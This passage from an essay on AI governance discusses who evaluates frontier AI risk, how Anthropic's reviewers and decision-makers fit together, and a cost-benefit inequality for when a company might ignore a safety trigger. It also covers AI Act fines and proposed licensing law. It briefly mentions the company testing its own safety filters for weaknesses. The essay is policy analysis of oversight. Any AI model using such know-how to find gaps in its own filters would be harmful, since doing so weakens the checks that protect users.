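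It also matters who takes the measurement. A tide gauge at Southend gives the same figure whoever has to pay for the wall, but an AI company builds the model, designs many of the tests and loses money if the result is bad. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February, of finding weaknesses in the company's filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. In October the company compared the two, declared the goal complete and removed it from the list. The claim may well be accurate, but nobody outside the company assessed it.

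Outside reviewers have a limited role under Anthropic's policy. The company must commission a full review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out important information. Since April, the trust can also request a review. Reviewers have some influence because they may publish their disagreements. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that METR questioned the methods of one Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. But the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks.

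Someone who can ignore a trigger will be tempted to do so when it is expensive. If ignoring it brings a gain of b, and there is a chance d of being caught and losing c, then ignoring it pays whenever

b > d × c.

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a large company's yearly worldwide turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, for most breaches. A company that expects to gain more than this from an early release could treat the fine as a business expense, especially if it thinks detection is unlikely. A regulator that can block the release is harder to ignore, because the company would then lose that gain.

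Amodei now wants a law of this kind. According to Mathur, government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable. Such a law would meet Anthropic's main objection to its old pledge, since rivals would have to stop too. Critics doubt that the company would accept a strict version. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, who has criticised several of Anthropic's decisions, faulted an earlier draft bill from the company for overriding significant parts of state law and setting an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. With a bar that high, a legal trigger might be no more reliable than a voluntary one.

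Planners can also make a trigger easier to act on by reducing the expense or delay involved. Land that the Environment Agency reserves along the Thames today would be far more expensive in 2040 if people had built on it. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If they work, the next rise in its security standards should require a shorter delay.
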